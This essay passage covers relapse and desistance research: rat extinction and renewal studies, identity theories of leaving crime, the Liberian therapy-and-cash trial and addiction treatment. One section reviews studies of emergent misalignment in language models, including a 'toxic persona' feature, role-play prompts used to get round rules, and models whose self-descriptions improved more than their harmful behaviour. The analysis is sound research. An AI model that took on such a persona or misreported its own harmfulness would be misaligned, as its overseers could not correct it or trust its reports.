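Hans Crombag and Yavin Shaham applied the ABA design to addiction research in 2002. They trained rats to press a lever for injections of heroin mixed with cocaine. After 10 sessions, the rats had 20 extinction sessions without the drug, some rats in the same chamber and others in a different one. The researchers then tested all the rats in the original chamber, where the lever still delivered no drug. According to Bouton, the rats that had undergone extinction in the other chamber resumed pressing about as often as they had when extinction began. Researchers have since found the same effect with heroin or cocaine alone, alcohol, nicotine and methamphetamine.

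A single cue can have a similar effect without any change of place. *The Winding Road to Relapse* (Namba, Tomek and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure in which a light or tone comes on with every dose during training. The experimenter then withholds both the drug and the cue until the rat stops pressing. When pressing turns the cue on again, the rat resumes, although it gets no drug. Presenting the cue regardless of what the rat does does not restart the pressing. The rat therefore seems to be working for the cue, which has become a small reward in itself, and it stops after repeated tests. This standard test covers only some of the cues a drinker meets, because he does nothing to produce others, such as the sight of a bottle in a shop window.

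To study relapse brought on by stress or by a dose of the drug itself, researchers often use place preference. They give a rat cocaine in one of two compartments until it prefers to stay there, then extinguish the preference by putting the rat there without cocaine. Kuhn, Kalivas and Bobadilla (2019), in *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models*, report that electric shocks, confinement or a forced swim can bring the preference back. In an experiment by Sanchez and Sorg, a smell or tone that had earlier accompanied a shock was enough to revive it, even though that cue had never been connected with cocaine. In another experiment, by Mueller and Stewart, the preference lasted for weeks, disappeared with extinction, and returned rapidly after an injection of cocaine.

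Abstinence without extinction can increase drug seeking. After rats learn to take a drug, the longer they are kept away from it, the more they press for the light that was paired with it. Researchers call this the incubation of craving. It doesn't affect every trigger equally. In a methamphetamine study by Adhikary and colleagues (2017), the response to the cue grew over time, but the responses to the old chamber and to a dose of the drug did not.

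Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse*, that more stimulating housing during abstinence prevented and even reversed the incubation of cocaine craving in rats, but that the benefit faded when the rats returned to normal housing. This fits the view that surroundings hold a change in place.

The old setting, a drug cue and a dose of the drug trigger relapse through brain circuits that overlap but are not identical. The nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, has an outer shell and an inner core. When researchers switch off the shell, rats seek cocaine, heroin or alcohol less on returning to the old setting, but they still respond to a cue or a dose. Switching off the core weakens all of these forms of relapse. The hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, sends signals to the shell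 and to the prefrontal cortex. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* (Goode and Maren, 2018) concludes that the signals to the prefrontal cortex suppress the memory of extinction during relapse to both fear and drugs. Once the drug is available again, relearning depends more on the circuits that drive the pursuit of reward. A treatment that weakened a patient's memory of places might therefore help prevent a lapse, but not slow the relapse if a lapse occurred.

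### How far the rat experiments apply to people

Collins and Brandon (2002) had social drinkers see and smell beer 7 to 10 times in a distinctive room, without drinking any. Their urge to drink fell, and they produced less saliva. When they faced the beer in a different room, between 69% and 92% of the lost urge and salivation returned. Mystkowski and colleagues (2002) gave students who feared spiders one session with a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the lost distress returned in the other place, compared with 7.5% in the same place.

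Extinction in people therefore depends on the setting too, though neither experiment tested addicted patients or measured relapse. Only 45–65% of participants typically show renewal in learning tasks that don't involve fear, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*. The human experiments mostly used new settings, which produce weaker renewal in rats, so they may underestimate renewal when a patient goes home.

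Studies of patients come closer to relapse itself but are less able to separate its causes. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that patients whose brains respond more strongly to drug cues have stronger cravings and a higher risk of relapse, and that stress hormones strongly predict relapse and treatment failure, but they don't say how large these effects are. People with a more severe addiction may also have stronger reactions to cues, more stressful lives and a higher risk of relapse for other reasons. The rat experiments avoid this problem by assigning animals to settings and triggers, but most used males, and none included anything like losing a job or arguing with a wife. Together, the two kinds of study provide good evidence that cues and stress contribute to relapse in people, but they don't show what share of relapses cues and stress cause.

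### Why cue-exposure therapy disappointed

Cue-exposure therapy is based on the idea that if cues bring on relapse, extinguishing the response to them should prevent it. A patient looks at, holds or smells a drink until the urge fades. Similar treatment works well for phobias, but a 2002 review by Conklin and Tiffany found no good evidence that cue exposure worked for addiction. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues still describe its long-term results as limited.

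The usual explanation is that the clinic is context B and the patient's kitchen is context A. This explanation is incomplete, because a therapist's office is also context B for someone with a phobia. Patients with anxiety do relapse (in one eight-year study of women treated for panic disorder, the cumulative probability was 64%), but exposure still helps many of them. One relevant difference is that a woman who has lost her fear of spiders usually comes to no harm when she next meets one at home, which gives her another extinction trial, while a drinker who gives in at home gets alcohol and starts to relearn the old association.

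Cue exposure may also extinguish the wrong thing. In one of their 2011 experiments, Bouton and colleagues gave rats many extra sessions in the original chamber (A) with the lever withdrawn. This did not weaken renewal. In their AAB experiments, a quarter as many sessions in the original chamber with the lever present had greatly reduced pressing there. A patient who looks at a glass of whisky in a clinic is like the rats without a lever, because he learns about the glass but doesn't practise not drinking when he is free to drink.

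Carrying out extinction in several places may reduce relapse, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Gunther and colleagues, rats learned a fear in one setting and lost it in three others. This reduced the fear they later showed in a fifth setting but probably didn't abolish it. Extinction in three settings protected rats less well when they had learned the fear in three settings instead of one. This may limit the method's use for heavy drinkers, most of whom have drunk in far more than three places. In 2006 Bouton's own laboratory reported that extinction in several settings doesn't necessarily make relapse less likely.

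Reminders of treatment look more promising, at least against renewal. In the beer experiment, the urge came back less strongly if people in the new room had the same distinctive pencil and clipboard as before. *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal* (Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa, 2025) reports a similar benefit with students on a prediction task. But a reminder may stop working once the drug is back. In rats that had learned to work for alcohol, a signal from extinction reduced renewal but did not slow reacquisition.

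Extinction itself has the same limitation. In another alcohol experiment in the 2026 review, rats that had undergone extinction started drinking later when alcohol became available again, but they drank similar amounts overall to rats that had not. They were less willing to work hard for each drink than the other rats, though both groups worked harder than they had when they first learned to drink.

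A newer method tries to change the old memory. Recalling a memory may make it briefly unstable, so researchers prompt recall just before extinction. In a study of smokers, one group watched a video about smoking before extinction on two consecutive days, while a control group watched a neutral video. Over the next month, the first group reported smoking fewer cigarettes a day than the control group. At the end of the month they also had less carbon monoxide in their breath, which supports their reports. The effect on craving was modest, and a reduction in smoking doesn't show that the method helps people quit. The method has also failed in at least some experiments with rats trained to work for nicotine, so the result in smokers needs to be replicated.

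### The objection that people choose to stop

People seldom give up a drug because it has stopped working. A man may quit drinking because his wife has threatened to leave or his doctor has shown him a scan of his liver, though he can usually still buy a drink that would have its usual effect. In *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*, Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018) accept this objection to their field's experiments, acknowledging that human abstinence rarely involves extinction and usually begins while the drug is available.

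Their reply is an ABA experiment that uses punishment instead of extinction. Rats press a lever for alcohol in chamber A. In chamber B the lever still delivers alcohol, but some presses also bring an electric shock, and the rats largely stop. Back in A, with neither alcohol nor shocks, they start pressing again. Researchers have found the same with cocaine. Shocks at random moments, unrelated to pressing, don't reduce drug taking in B, so the rats stop because pressing brings shocks, not because the chamber frightens them. The effect of punishment therefore depends on the setting, as the effect of extinction does.

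The two kinds of abstinence still differ in the brain. Switching off part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward, reduced the return to cocaine seeking after extinction but increased it after punishment. A drug that prevents relapse in extinction experiments could therefore fail, or do harm, in patients who stopped because of the consequences. Punishment also does not work on every animal. In a methamphetamine experiment, some rats kept pressing for the drug despite increasingly strong shocks, although they had taken no more of it beforehand than the rats that stopped.

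Researchers have tried to make rats' abstinence closer to a free choice. In one procedure, a rat must cross an electrified barrier to reach the drug, and the experimenter raises the current until the rat stays away. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues therefore doubt that this abstinence is voluntary. After this kind of abstinence, rats sought the opioid oxycodone more strongly than before. Goode and Maren likewise report that craving can grow during both voluntary and forced abstinence.

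Rats do better when they can choose another rat's company over the drug. Social contact greatly reduced relapse even after long abstinence, especially if the companion had never had the drug. Company can also promote relapse. In one experiment, a social cue that had accompanied cocaine brought back drug seeking more strongly than a light did, and the rats did not relapse without the social cue. This is close to Warr's view of delinquent friends, except that the friends may also act as cues. But a rat that prefers company to cocaine is only choosing between two rewards. Many people who quit say they are no longer the kind of person who uses drugs, and experiments on rats cannot test whether that protects them.

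## The view that lasting change must reach identity

Suppose a builder hires two men who left prison in the same week. Two years later, one leads a small crew, while the other quit turning up after a month and went back to burglary. They were given the same job, so the explanation probably lies in the men. On the third view, a new setting helps only people who have begun to see themselves differently. The job helped the first man, on this view, because he was ready to become a builder, while the second still saw himself as a burglar.

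If the builder goes bankrupt, Sampson and Laub's theory of informal social control predicts that the man who kept his job is now at risk. The identity view predicts that he will stay out of trouble and look for other work if his idea of himself has changed.

### Giordano's four steps

Giordano, Cernkovich and Rudolph (2002), in *Gender, Crime, and Desistance*, developed an influential version of this view from a study of young offenders in Ohio. In 1982 they interviewed all 127 girls in the state's only institution for delinquent girls, along with 127 boys from three institutions for boys. In 1995 they again interviewed 85% of those presumed alive, then about 29 years old. Forty-four of the second interviews took place in prison.

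They first checked whether a steady job and a close marriage were associated with less crime, as Sampson and Laub had found among white men who came of age around the 1950s. In Ohio the links were weak. On a scale where 0 means no link, the association with crime in the past year was −0.07 for a stable job, −0.05 for closeness to a partner and −0.11 for closeness to children, and none of these differed reliably from zero. Adding all three to the analysis raised the share of variation it explained from 12% to 13%. But with only 197 people, the analysis could easily have missed a modest benefit of marriage or work.

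The researchers then studied the life stories told by 97 of the women and 83 of the men, many with transcripts of more than 100 pages. From these they derived a theory of cognitive transformation, in which a person who stops offending typically goes through four changes of mind.

The process begins with openness to change. A woman who has stolen and used drugs since her teens comes to believe she could live differently and wants to. This is seldom enough, so she also needs what the paper calls a "hook for change", such as a job, a partner, a child or a religious conversion. She has to see it as a chance worth taking and as incompatible with crime, since a woman can be devoted to her husband and still steal. Next she forms a "replacement self", a picture of a respectable person she could become, and uses it to judge what someone like her would do. In the last step, the old behaviour loses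 its appeal. She no longer needs her children as a reason to turn down drugs, because she has stopped thinking of drugs as something she might want.

The theory differs most clearly from Sampson and Laub's in this last step. Control theorists usually treat the wish to offend as roughly constant and explain good behaviour by whatever restrains it. Giordano and colleagues think the wish itself can fade. They therefore expect a replacement self to keep people from offending where a marriage can't, for example after a divorce or in places where the spouse never goes. Two interviews thirteen years apart can hardly test this, because a test would require observing people before and after they lose their hooks.

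They also cite a study by Christopher Uggen in which older offenders on a work programme were more likely than younger ones to give up crime. This resembles the case of the two men on the building site, if age is a sign of readiness. But older offenders differ from younger ones in many other ways.

### What people say after they have changed

The life stories have one strength as evidence, which is that the women and men raised the subject of identity themselves. The interviewers didn't ask about it and had no instructions to look for it. The weakness is that people told these stories after they had changed, or had come to believe they had. Someone who drifted out of crime because she was busy with a job and a baby may later remember a decision. Laub and Sampson's "desistance by default" would then produce much the same stories as a change of identity.

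Giordano and colleagues were aware of this and distinguished "change talk" from changes in behaviour. They gave less weight to a story of reform told in the basement of a crack house than to one told by a woman who had just come home from work. But their method did not fully separate the two. The raters who decided which people had stopped offending used the life stories as well as arrest records and answers about recent crimes, so a persuasive story could help someone count as reformed. The raters then counted hooks only in the stories of people who had stopped or were making progress, so the counts can't show whether people who continued offending named the same hooks just as often.

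For *Making Good* (2001), the criminologist Shadd Maruna interviewed people with long criminal records in Liverpool and compared 30 who were giving up crime with 20 of similar background who were still committing it. The active offenders tended to tell what Maruna called a condemnation script. They thought that poverty, addiction or a criminal record had settled their future, and many said they were tired of crime but saw no way out. Those who were stopping told a redemption script, in which they had always been decent underneath, bad circumstances had led them astray, and somebody had eventually believed in them. Many now wanted to help others avoid the same mistakes, often as counsellors or youth workers.

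In Giordano's theory a good self replaces a bad one, while Maruna's interviewees said they had recovered a good self they had always had. They also often excused their past and could be unrealistically hopeful about their future. This fits poorly with programmes that treat full acceptance of blame as a condition of reform. People may find it easier to change if they don't have to think of themselves as wicked.

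Maruna's comparison group makes his evidence better than a collection of success stories, but it doesn't establish whether the men's scripts or their situations came first. Men who have stayed out of trouble for two years have more reason to be hopeful than men expecting another sentence, so their scripts may accurately describe their situations without having caused them.

Ray Paternoster and Shawn Bushway took the firmest position on the order of events, in *Desistance and the "Feared Self"* (2009). They argue that an offender keeps his criminal identity as long as it seems to benefit him. He explains each setback separately: he was arrested because he was unlucky, and his girlfriend left because she was unreasonable. At some point he connects these failures and blames them on the way he lives. He then imagines who he will become, perhaps an old man alone in a cell. This is his feared self,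 and he starts changing to avoid it. He looks for a proper job, and for friends who would approve of it, only after he has started to change.

If they are right, steady work is often a sign that a man has already decided to stop offending, and their theory is a serious alternative to Sampson and Laub's account. But their paper is mainly a theoretical argument based on other people's research, including interviews with the same weakness as Giordano's. Fear of a bad end is also common among people who keep offending for years, as Maruna's active offenders show. To support the theory, researchers would have to measure the fear in advance and show that it predicted who stopped.

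### The Liberian trial of therapy and cash

A stronger test would try to change how people think, choose participants at random, and leave everyone living where they were. A trial in Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, came close. It began in 2009, six years after a long period of civil war ended, and recruited 999 men active in crime and violence. Their average age was 25, and only about a third of the city's high-risk men were former fighters.

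The treatment was a form of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice harmful automatic thoughts and to practise other responses. For eight weeks, groups of 20 men met three times a week for three or four hours. Most of the leaders had been criminals or members of armed groups. Between meetings, they visited the men at home or at work. They taught the men to control impulses, plan ahead and deal with anger. They also encouraged the men to dress and behave like ordinary members of society, and to see themselves that way instead of as outcasts, which is an unusual aim for this kind of therapy.

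A public draw decided which men were offered the therapy. After the therapy ended, a second draw, which the men had not expected, decided who received $200 in cash. The two draws created four groups: therapy only, cash only, both and neither. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reported the results after one year, and *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reported them after about ten. By then 103 men had died, and the researchers interviewed 833 men, or 93% of those not known to be dead.

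The main outcome was an index of seven behaviours and attitudes, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon. The table shows how each group differed from the men who received neither treatment, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the men's scores varied. Negative numbers mean less antisocial behaviour. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

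| Group | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 (p = 0.005) | −0.08 (p = 0.36) | −0.20 (p = 0.059) |
| Cash only | −0.08 (p = 0.39) | +0.13 (p = 0.18) | −0.08 (p = 0.48) |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 (p = 0.001) | −0.25 (p = 0.005) | −0.25 (p = 0.019) |

The effects of therapy combined with cash lasted. The effects of therapy alone probably lasted too, although the ten-year result falls just short of statistical significance and reaches it in only some alternative analyses. The difference between the two therapy groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Cash alone had no detectable effect at any point.

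These results were unexpected. The effect of therapy without cash had seemed to fade after one year, and almost all of the 30 scholars who submitted forecasts expected it to have no effect after ten. The abstract of the ten-year paper calls the later effect of therapy alone "significantly greater" than the earlier one, but the difference is not significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.41). The one-year estimate may have been low by chance, in which case the effect did not fade and then recover.

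Ten years later, men in the comparison group reported about 1.8 thefts or robberies in the previous two weeks, while men in either therapy group reported roughly half as many. Nearly all of the benefit went to the quarter of men who were most antisocial at the start. Among them, the index fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy alone and by 1.25 with therapy and cash. The effect on the other men was close to zero.

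The comparison group also improved, from 5.7 thefts or robberies a fortnight at the start to 1.8 after a year. Recruiters had probably found many of these men at their worst, when people tend to improve even without therapy. Without a comparison group, readers would have credited the therapy with an improvement that mostly would have happened anyway.

All of these outcomes depend on what the men told interviewers, and men who had been taught to disapprove of theft might have been less willing to admit it. To test for this at the one-year stage, local fieldworkers spent several days getting to know 240 of the men, and the researchers compared what the fieldworkers learned about theft, gambling, marijuana use and homelessness with the survey answers. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and the men who had had therapy were no more likely than the others to hide things. This doesn't rule out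 that the men who had had therapy hid more nine years later.

### What the trial says about identity

The trial is evidence against any strong form of the surroundings view. The programme didn't provide the men with new homes, wives or lasting jobs, and most of the small businesses they started with the cash failed within a year. Some of the men must have moved house over the decade, but random assignment should have spread those moves evenly across the groups unless the therapy itself prompted them. Therapy also didn't noticeably change the quality of the men's friendships, so Warr's explanation of why marriage reduces offending, that a man sees less of his old friends, doesn't seem to apply here.

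Whether the therapy worked by changing identity is much less clear. Blattman and colleagues measured identity and values by the men's attitudes to crime, their part in community life and the way they dressed. After ten years, this measure had changed by −0.04 standard deviations with therapy alone and +0.10 with therapy and cash, and neither figure differed reliably from zero. The clearest change was in patience and planning, which they measured partly with games played for real money and which rose by 0.25 in the group that had both treatments (p = 0.008). Self-regard and mental health also improved in that group, by 0.21 (p = 0.042), but with seven such measures, one or two could look significant by chance.

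A defender of the identity view could reply that attitudes and clothes are poor evidence of how a man sees himself, and the researchers agree that identity is hard to measure. She could also count self-regard as part of identity, but if she counts planning too, almost any lasting improvement will confirm her theory. The simplest reading is that the men learned to think further ahead and value themselves a little more, and kept doing both, whether or not they stopped feeling like outcasts.

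The researchers suspect that the cash helped by giving the men time to practise. A man with some money could eat, dress decently and stay off the street for a few months without stealing, while his new habits settled. This explanation treats the cash as a kind of extra therapy, which is close to the view that support must continue. It would also fit the results of a Chicago trial of nearly 5,000 high-school students by Heller and colleagues (2017), described in the ten-year paper. Arrests fell by about half among those in the programme, but the effect faded soon after it ended. The Chicago result is also a reason not to assume that eight weeks of therapy would have lasting effects elsewhere.

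### Persona features in language models

Researchers who study language models have a version of the identity view, in which misalignment comes from a persona the model has learned. A suggestion to rob a bank would be surprising from a model that had learned only to give bad advice about cars, but less so from one that had learned to answer as the kind of character who gives bad advice. In the second case, correcting the character should correct many other behaviors at once. The comparison with people is loose, because a persona is a pattern in a model's output and need not involve any view the model has of itself.

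In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such a pattern inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that breaks these lists down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable theme, such as legal language or sarcasm.

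They compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad data and picked the 1,000, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most. Then they steered the model with each one, adding the feature to the model's activations or subtracting it as the model wrote, to see how the answers changed. This left the ten features with the strongest control over misalignment.

The most powerful of these features, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responds in ordinary text mainly to the words of morally dubious characters. In chats it responds to prompts that ask a model to play a character in order to get round its rules. When the researchers added the feature to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a cartoon villain, and when they subtracted it from misaligned models, the models became less misaligned. This shows that the feature is a cause of the behaviour. Nobody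 has been able to show the same for a burglar's idea of himself, because no one can strengthen or weaken it directly and observe how his behaviour changes.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning on bad advice rewards whatever makes bad advice more likely, and that an easy way to do this is to strengthen a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining, which also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour. In support of this, changes in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

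The full results involve more than a single bad persona. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and different kinds of bad data strengthen different mixtures of features. Adding the toxic persona feature makes a model recommend more crimes but doesn't increase its factual errors, whereas adding one of the sarcasm features does increase them. The researchers named each feature by interpreting the texts that activate it, so the label "persona" is partly a guess.

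### How much a small correction repairs

If misalignment comes from a persona, a little training on good examples from almost any subject should reduce it everywhere. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Realigning it with secure code took 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, though the paper gives 120. They trained another copy of the misaligned model on correct health advice, and its misalignment score fell to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

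The health result is the best evidence that a persona can be corrected as a whole, but the correction was incomplete. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, all the bad behaviours declined, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps, about five times as long. The good advice seems to have stopped the misalignment from spreading to other subjects without fully removing the habit that started it. This gives more support to the view that old learning survives than the fall in the main score alone would. The researchers caution that light retraining may not work on other kinds of misalignment.

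It didn't work equally well on other models. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct ones. They gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the worst of its ten replies to each prompt on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. The full-size model scored 0.80 after training on the wrong answers and 0.18 after training on the correct ones. The average for all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, which means the two smaller models, mini and nano, averaged about 0.67 before the correction and about 0.55 after it. Before any fine-tuning, the three models had averaged 0.07.

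When the researchers trained nano on insecure and then secure code, its score even rose slightly, from 0.21 to 0.23, though a change that small may be noise. Model size may not be the only reason for nano's poor recovery, because the researchers trained it at a much lower learning rate than the others, so each example changed it less. But mini had the same learning rate as the full-size model and still recovered poorly from the wrong trivia. The score counts only the worst of ten replies to provocative prompts, which makes it a much harsher test than OpenAI's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

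Vaugrante and her colleagues also asked the models to describe themselves and to choose between good and bad courses of action. They emphasise that these answers changed with the models' behaviour, getting worse after the bad training and better after the good. But the answers recovered much further than the behaviour. Among the trivia models, the score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09 and the score for self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14, while actual harmfulness stayed at 0.43. This is Giordano's problem of change talk again. A developer who relied on the models' own accounts would have thought they were almost fully corrected.

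Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, raise a different doubt, about whether rapid realignment is what it seems. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, the correction seemed to have made the model immune to relapse. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training.

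They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to match and repeated the experiment, the immunity disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the realigned model again. The difference in length, which has nothing to do with values, had apparently made the correction look permanent.

The paper's abstract goes further and states that rapid realignment itself largely disappeared once the lengths matched. The reported results are narrower. Models still cycled between misalignment and realignment with matched lengths, and the paper doesn't state how many examples each shift took. The experiments also used a single model and mostly a single dataset, so they don't show that answer length explains OpenAI's results with GPT-4o.

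Rao and colleagues also searched for a sign of misalignment inside the model and found none that reliably matched its behaviour. They tracked changes in a small set of added weights and did not look for persona features, so their failure to find a sign is not evidence against the toxic persona. Their results do weaken the argument that fast realignment must be deep, and a persona that a few dozen examples can correct may be just as easy to corrupt again.

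## The view that recovery needs continuing support

The Chicago programme for high-school students stopped reducing arrests soon after it ended. On this view, the programme may have worked for as long as it ran, as blood-pressure tablets work for as long as a patient takes them, and the mistake may have been to stop it.

### The comparison with chronic illness

If a patient's blood pressure falls while he takes tablets and rises when he stops, his doctor concludes that the tablets work and prescribes them again. But if a heroin user stays clean during a month in a clinic and relapses afterwards, people tend to conclude that the clinic failed. In 2000 Thomas McLellan, an American addiction researcher, and three colleagues argued that people should draw the same conclusion in both cases. According to *Treating equivalent cases differently*, they found drug dependence similar to illnesses such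 as type 2 diabetes in who is vulnerable to it, how it begins and what course it takes. *Workplace Supported Recovery from Substance Use Disorders* adds that when patients don't keep up their treatment, symptoms return about as often in addiction as in type 1 diabetes. The similar rates prove little, though, because a return of symptoms means something different in each illness.

The argument also has a gap, because symptoms return after a useless treatment too. Unless patients did better during treatment than they would have done without it, a relapse after discharge doesn't suggest that the treatment was working. Researchers need to show that benefit first, then check patients again after treatment stops. They have sometimes checked only once, and very early. *Prior National Drug Abuse Treatment Clinical Trials Network (CTN) opioid use disorder* describes two early trials that defined success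 as completing a 13-day course of decreasing doses and passing a urine test on day 13. That shows whether patients got through withdrawal, but not whether they were still off opioids a month later.

### The objection that most people recover

*Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* points out that, in surveys, most people who had ever been addicted no longer were, which suggests that addiction isn't usually a lifelong illness. In an American survey of 19,000 people in the early 1980s, more than half of those who had become dependent on drugs by the age of 24 later reported no drug-related symptoms. By the age of 37, about three quarters reported none. Later national surveys, which also covered alcohol, found that 77% and 86% of people who had ever been addicted had been free of such problems for the past year. *Is alcohol dependence best viewed as a chronic relapsing disorder?* argues that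 most people with alcohol dependence don't behave as if they had a chronic relapsing disorder, and that the label may lead to bad decisions about how to help them.

*Recovery support services as part of the continuum of care* (Day, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a review for those who commission treatment in England, cites survey data suggesting that half of people with a significant addiction recover without professional help or mutual-help groups. Clinicians rarely meet these people, but do see the patients who keep relapsing. The prospects are fairly good even for people who seek recovery. *Recovery housing for substance use disorder* (Vilsaint, Tansey and colleagues, 2025) puts the share who eventually reach lasting remission at 70–75%, though most need several attempts.

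The surveys have weaknesses too. They leave out people who died of addiction, and a year without problems doesn't mean the danger is over. Day and colleagues report that after someone reaches sustained remission, it can take another four or five years for the risk of addiction in the following year to fall below 15%, the rate in the general population.

The view is therefore most plausible for people with severe addictions. Treating everyone who has ever been addicted as a patient for life would waste a good deal of money, and might persuade some people that they were sicker than they were. Even for severe cases, the comparison with asthma doesn't show how long support must last or whether it can be reduced over time.

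### Marlatt's account of how a lapse becomes a relapse

The American psychologist Alan Marlatt hoped that patients could learn to manage without a clinic. In the late 1970s and 1980s he developed relapse prevention, a therapy built around the situations in which people relapse. These high-risk situations, as he called them, typically include a bad mood, a quarrel, or an evening with friends who are drinking.

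Suppose a man who has been sober for four months quarrels with his brother at a family party, beside a table of beer. If he has a way of coping, such as going for a walk or ringing a friend, he will probably stay sober that evening. Staying sober will also make him more confident of coping next time, which lowers his risk further. If he has no plan and expects a beer to calm him down, he will probably drink one.

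In Marlatt's account, the man's response to the first beer depends on how he explains it to himself. He had promised never to drink again, and he may take the beer as proof that he has no willpower and never will. He then feels guilty, and drinking is how he usually deals with guilt. He may also think his four months of sobriety are gone, so he has nothing left to protect. Marlatt called this reaction the abstinence violation effect. If the man decides instead that the quarrel caught him unprepared, he can put the glass down and plan for the next family party.

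A therapist therefore helps patients list their own high-risk situations, rehearse what they will do in each, and agree on a plan for stopping after a lapse. Bouton's explanation is instead that one drink leads to another because it has so often done so before. Both processes could operate in the same person, but a rat could have only the one Bouton describes, because the other depends on feeling that one has broken a promise.

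If the therapy works as Marlatt intended, its benefit should outlast the sessions, because the patient keeps the skills. Day and colleagues reviewed face-to-face programmes, including relapse-prevention training, that follow an initial treatment and run for eight to 26 sessions over three to six months. They found only modest and inconsistent benefits over usual care. But usual care typically included group sessions on coping with recovery and encouragement to join a mutual-help group, so these trials compared one kind of support with another.

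When support ends, patients may lose their gains, keep them with a little further help, or keep them with none. The kind of support seems to strongly affect which of these happens.

### What happens when medication stops

Buprenorphine is a long-acting opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving. In *Adjunctive counseling during brief and extended buprenorphine-naloxone treatment for prescription opioid dependence* (2011), Roger Weiss and colleagues tested what happens when patients stop taking it. They recruited 653 outpatients dependent on prescription opioids at ten American sites. All took buprenorphine combined with naloxone, which is added to discourage injecting.

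In the first phase, patients spent two weeks reaching a stable dose and two weeks tapering off it, and the researchers then followed them for eight weeks. Only 43 patients (6.6%) succeeded, which meant using little or no opioid according to their own reports and urine tests. Of those who failed, 360 entered a second phase, with 12 weeks of treatment, a four-week taper and another eight weeks of follow-up. At the end of treatment, 177 of them (49.2%) were succeeding, but eight weeks after the taper only 31 (8.6%) were. At least 146 of the 177 lost the benefit within 12 weeks of starting the taper.

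The researchers also randomly assigned patients to standard medical visits or to the same visits plus counselling. According to *Just call it "treatment"*, a standard visit lasted 15–20 minutes and a weekly counselling session 45–60 minutes. The extra counselling made no difference, either while patients were taking the medication or after they stopped. This suggests that a few months of counselling may not protect patients after the medication ends.

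Weiss's team randomised only the counselling, so the comparison of results during and after treatment is between the same patients at different times. Such a large fall is unlikely to be chance. The analogy with blood pressure is more open to doubt, because stopping an opioid causes withdrawal. Withdrawal may have driven some patients back to opioids, so not every relapse has to mean that an underlying illness had returned. The practical conclusion is much the same, since a patient who is doing well on buprenorphine takes a large risk by coming off it after three months.

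Some patients eventually manage without medication. *The multi-site Prescription Opioid Addiction Treatment Study* followed up participants by telephone 18 months after they entered the trial. More of them were abstinent than at the end of the trial. Those taking an opioid medication at the time of the follow-up were more likely to be doing well, but a sizeable number were doing well without one. However, the researchers reached only 252 of the 653 participants and may have missed many of those who were doing worst.

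The dispute over whether a patient who stays well on buprenorphine has recovered is partly about identity. *Just call it “treatment”* describes traditionalists in the recovery movement who say that remission through medication alone isn't genuine, because the person has not changed in himself or in his relations with others. Nobody says this about people who take tablets for blood pressure. The trial can't settle the dispute, but it shows what a patient risks by giving up his medication to count as recovered.

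### Rewards for clean tests

In contingency management, a patient earns a reward, such as money or a voucher, for meeting a set goal, most often a drug-free urine test. Learning theory suggests that abstinence should fade once the rewards stop, just as a rat trained to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food no longer comes.

While the rewards last, they work well for some drugs. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies), reports an effect of 0.70 standard deviations on abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine, which means that about 76% of patients offered rewards did better than the average patient without them. The effect on abstinence from illicit opioids was 0.58. An earlier meta-analysis by Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues (2017), *Contingency Management interventions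 for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, found that rewards reduced cocaine and tobacco use, but found no evidence that they reduced non-prescribed opiate use. It also reported a lack of evidence on long-term effects.

Other studies suggest that part of the benefit does last. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial with cocaine users who had finished two to four weeks of intensive outpatient treatment. The researchers randomly assigned them to 12 weeks of rewards, five months of individual cognitive behavioural therapy, both, or neither. The rewards had a significant benefit over the 18 months of follow-up, even though most of that period came after the rewards had ended, and patients who received both did best. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a newer meta-analysis in which patients were more likely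 to be abstinent a year after contingency management than a year after ordinary outpatient treatment or cognitive behavioural therapy.

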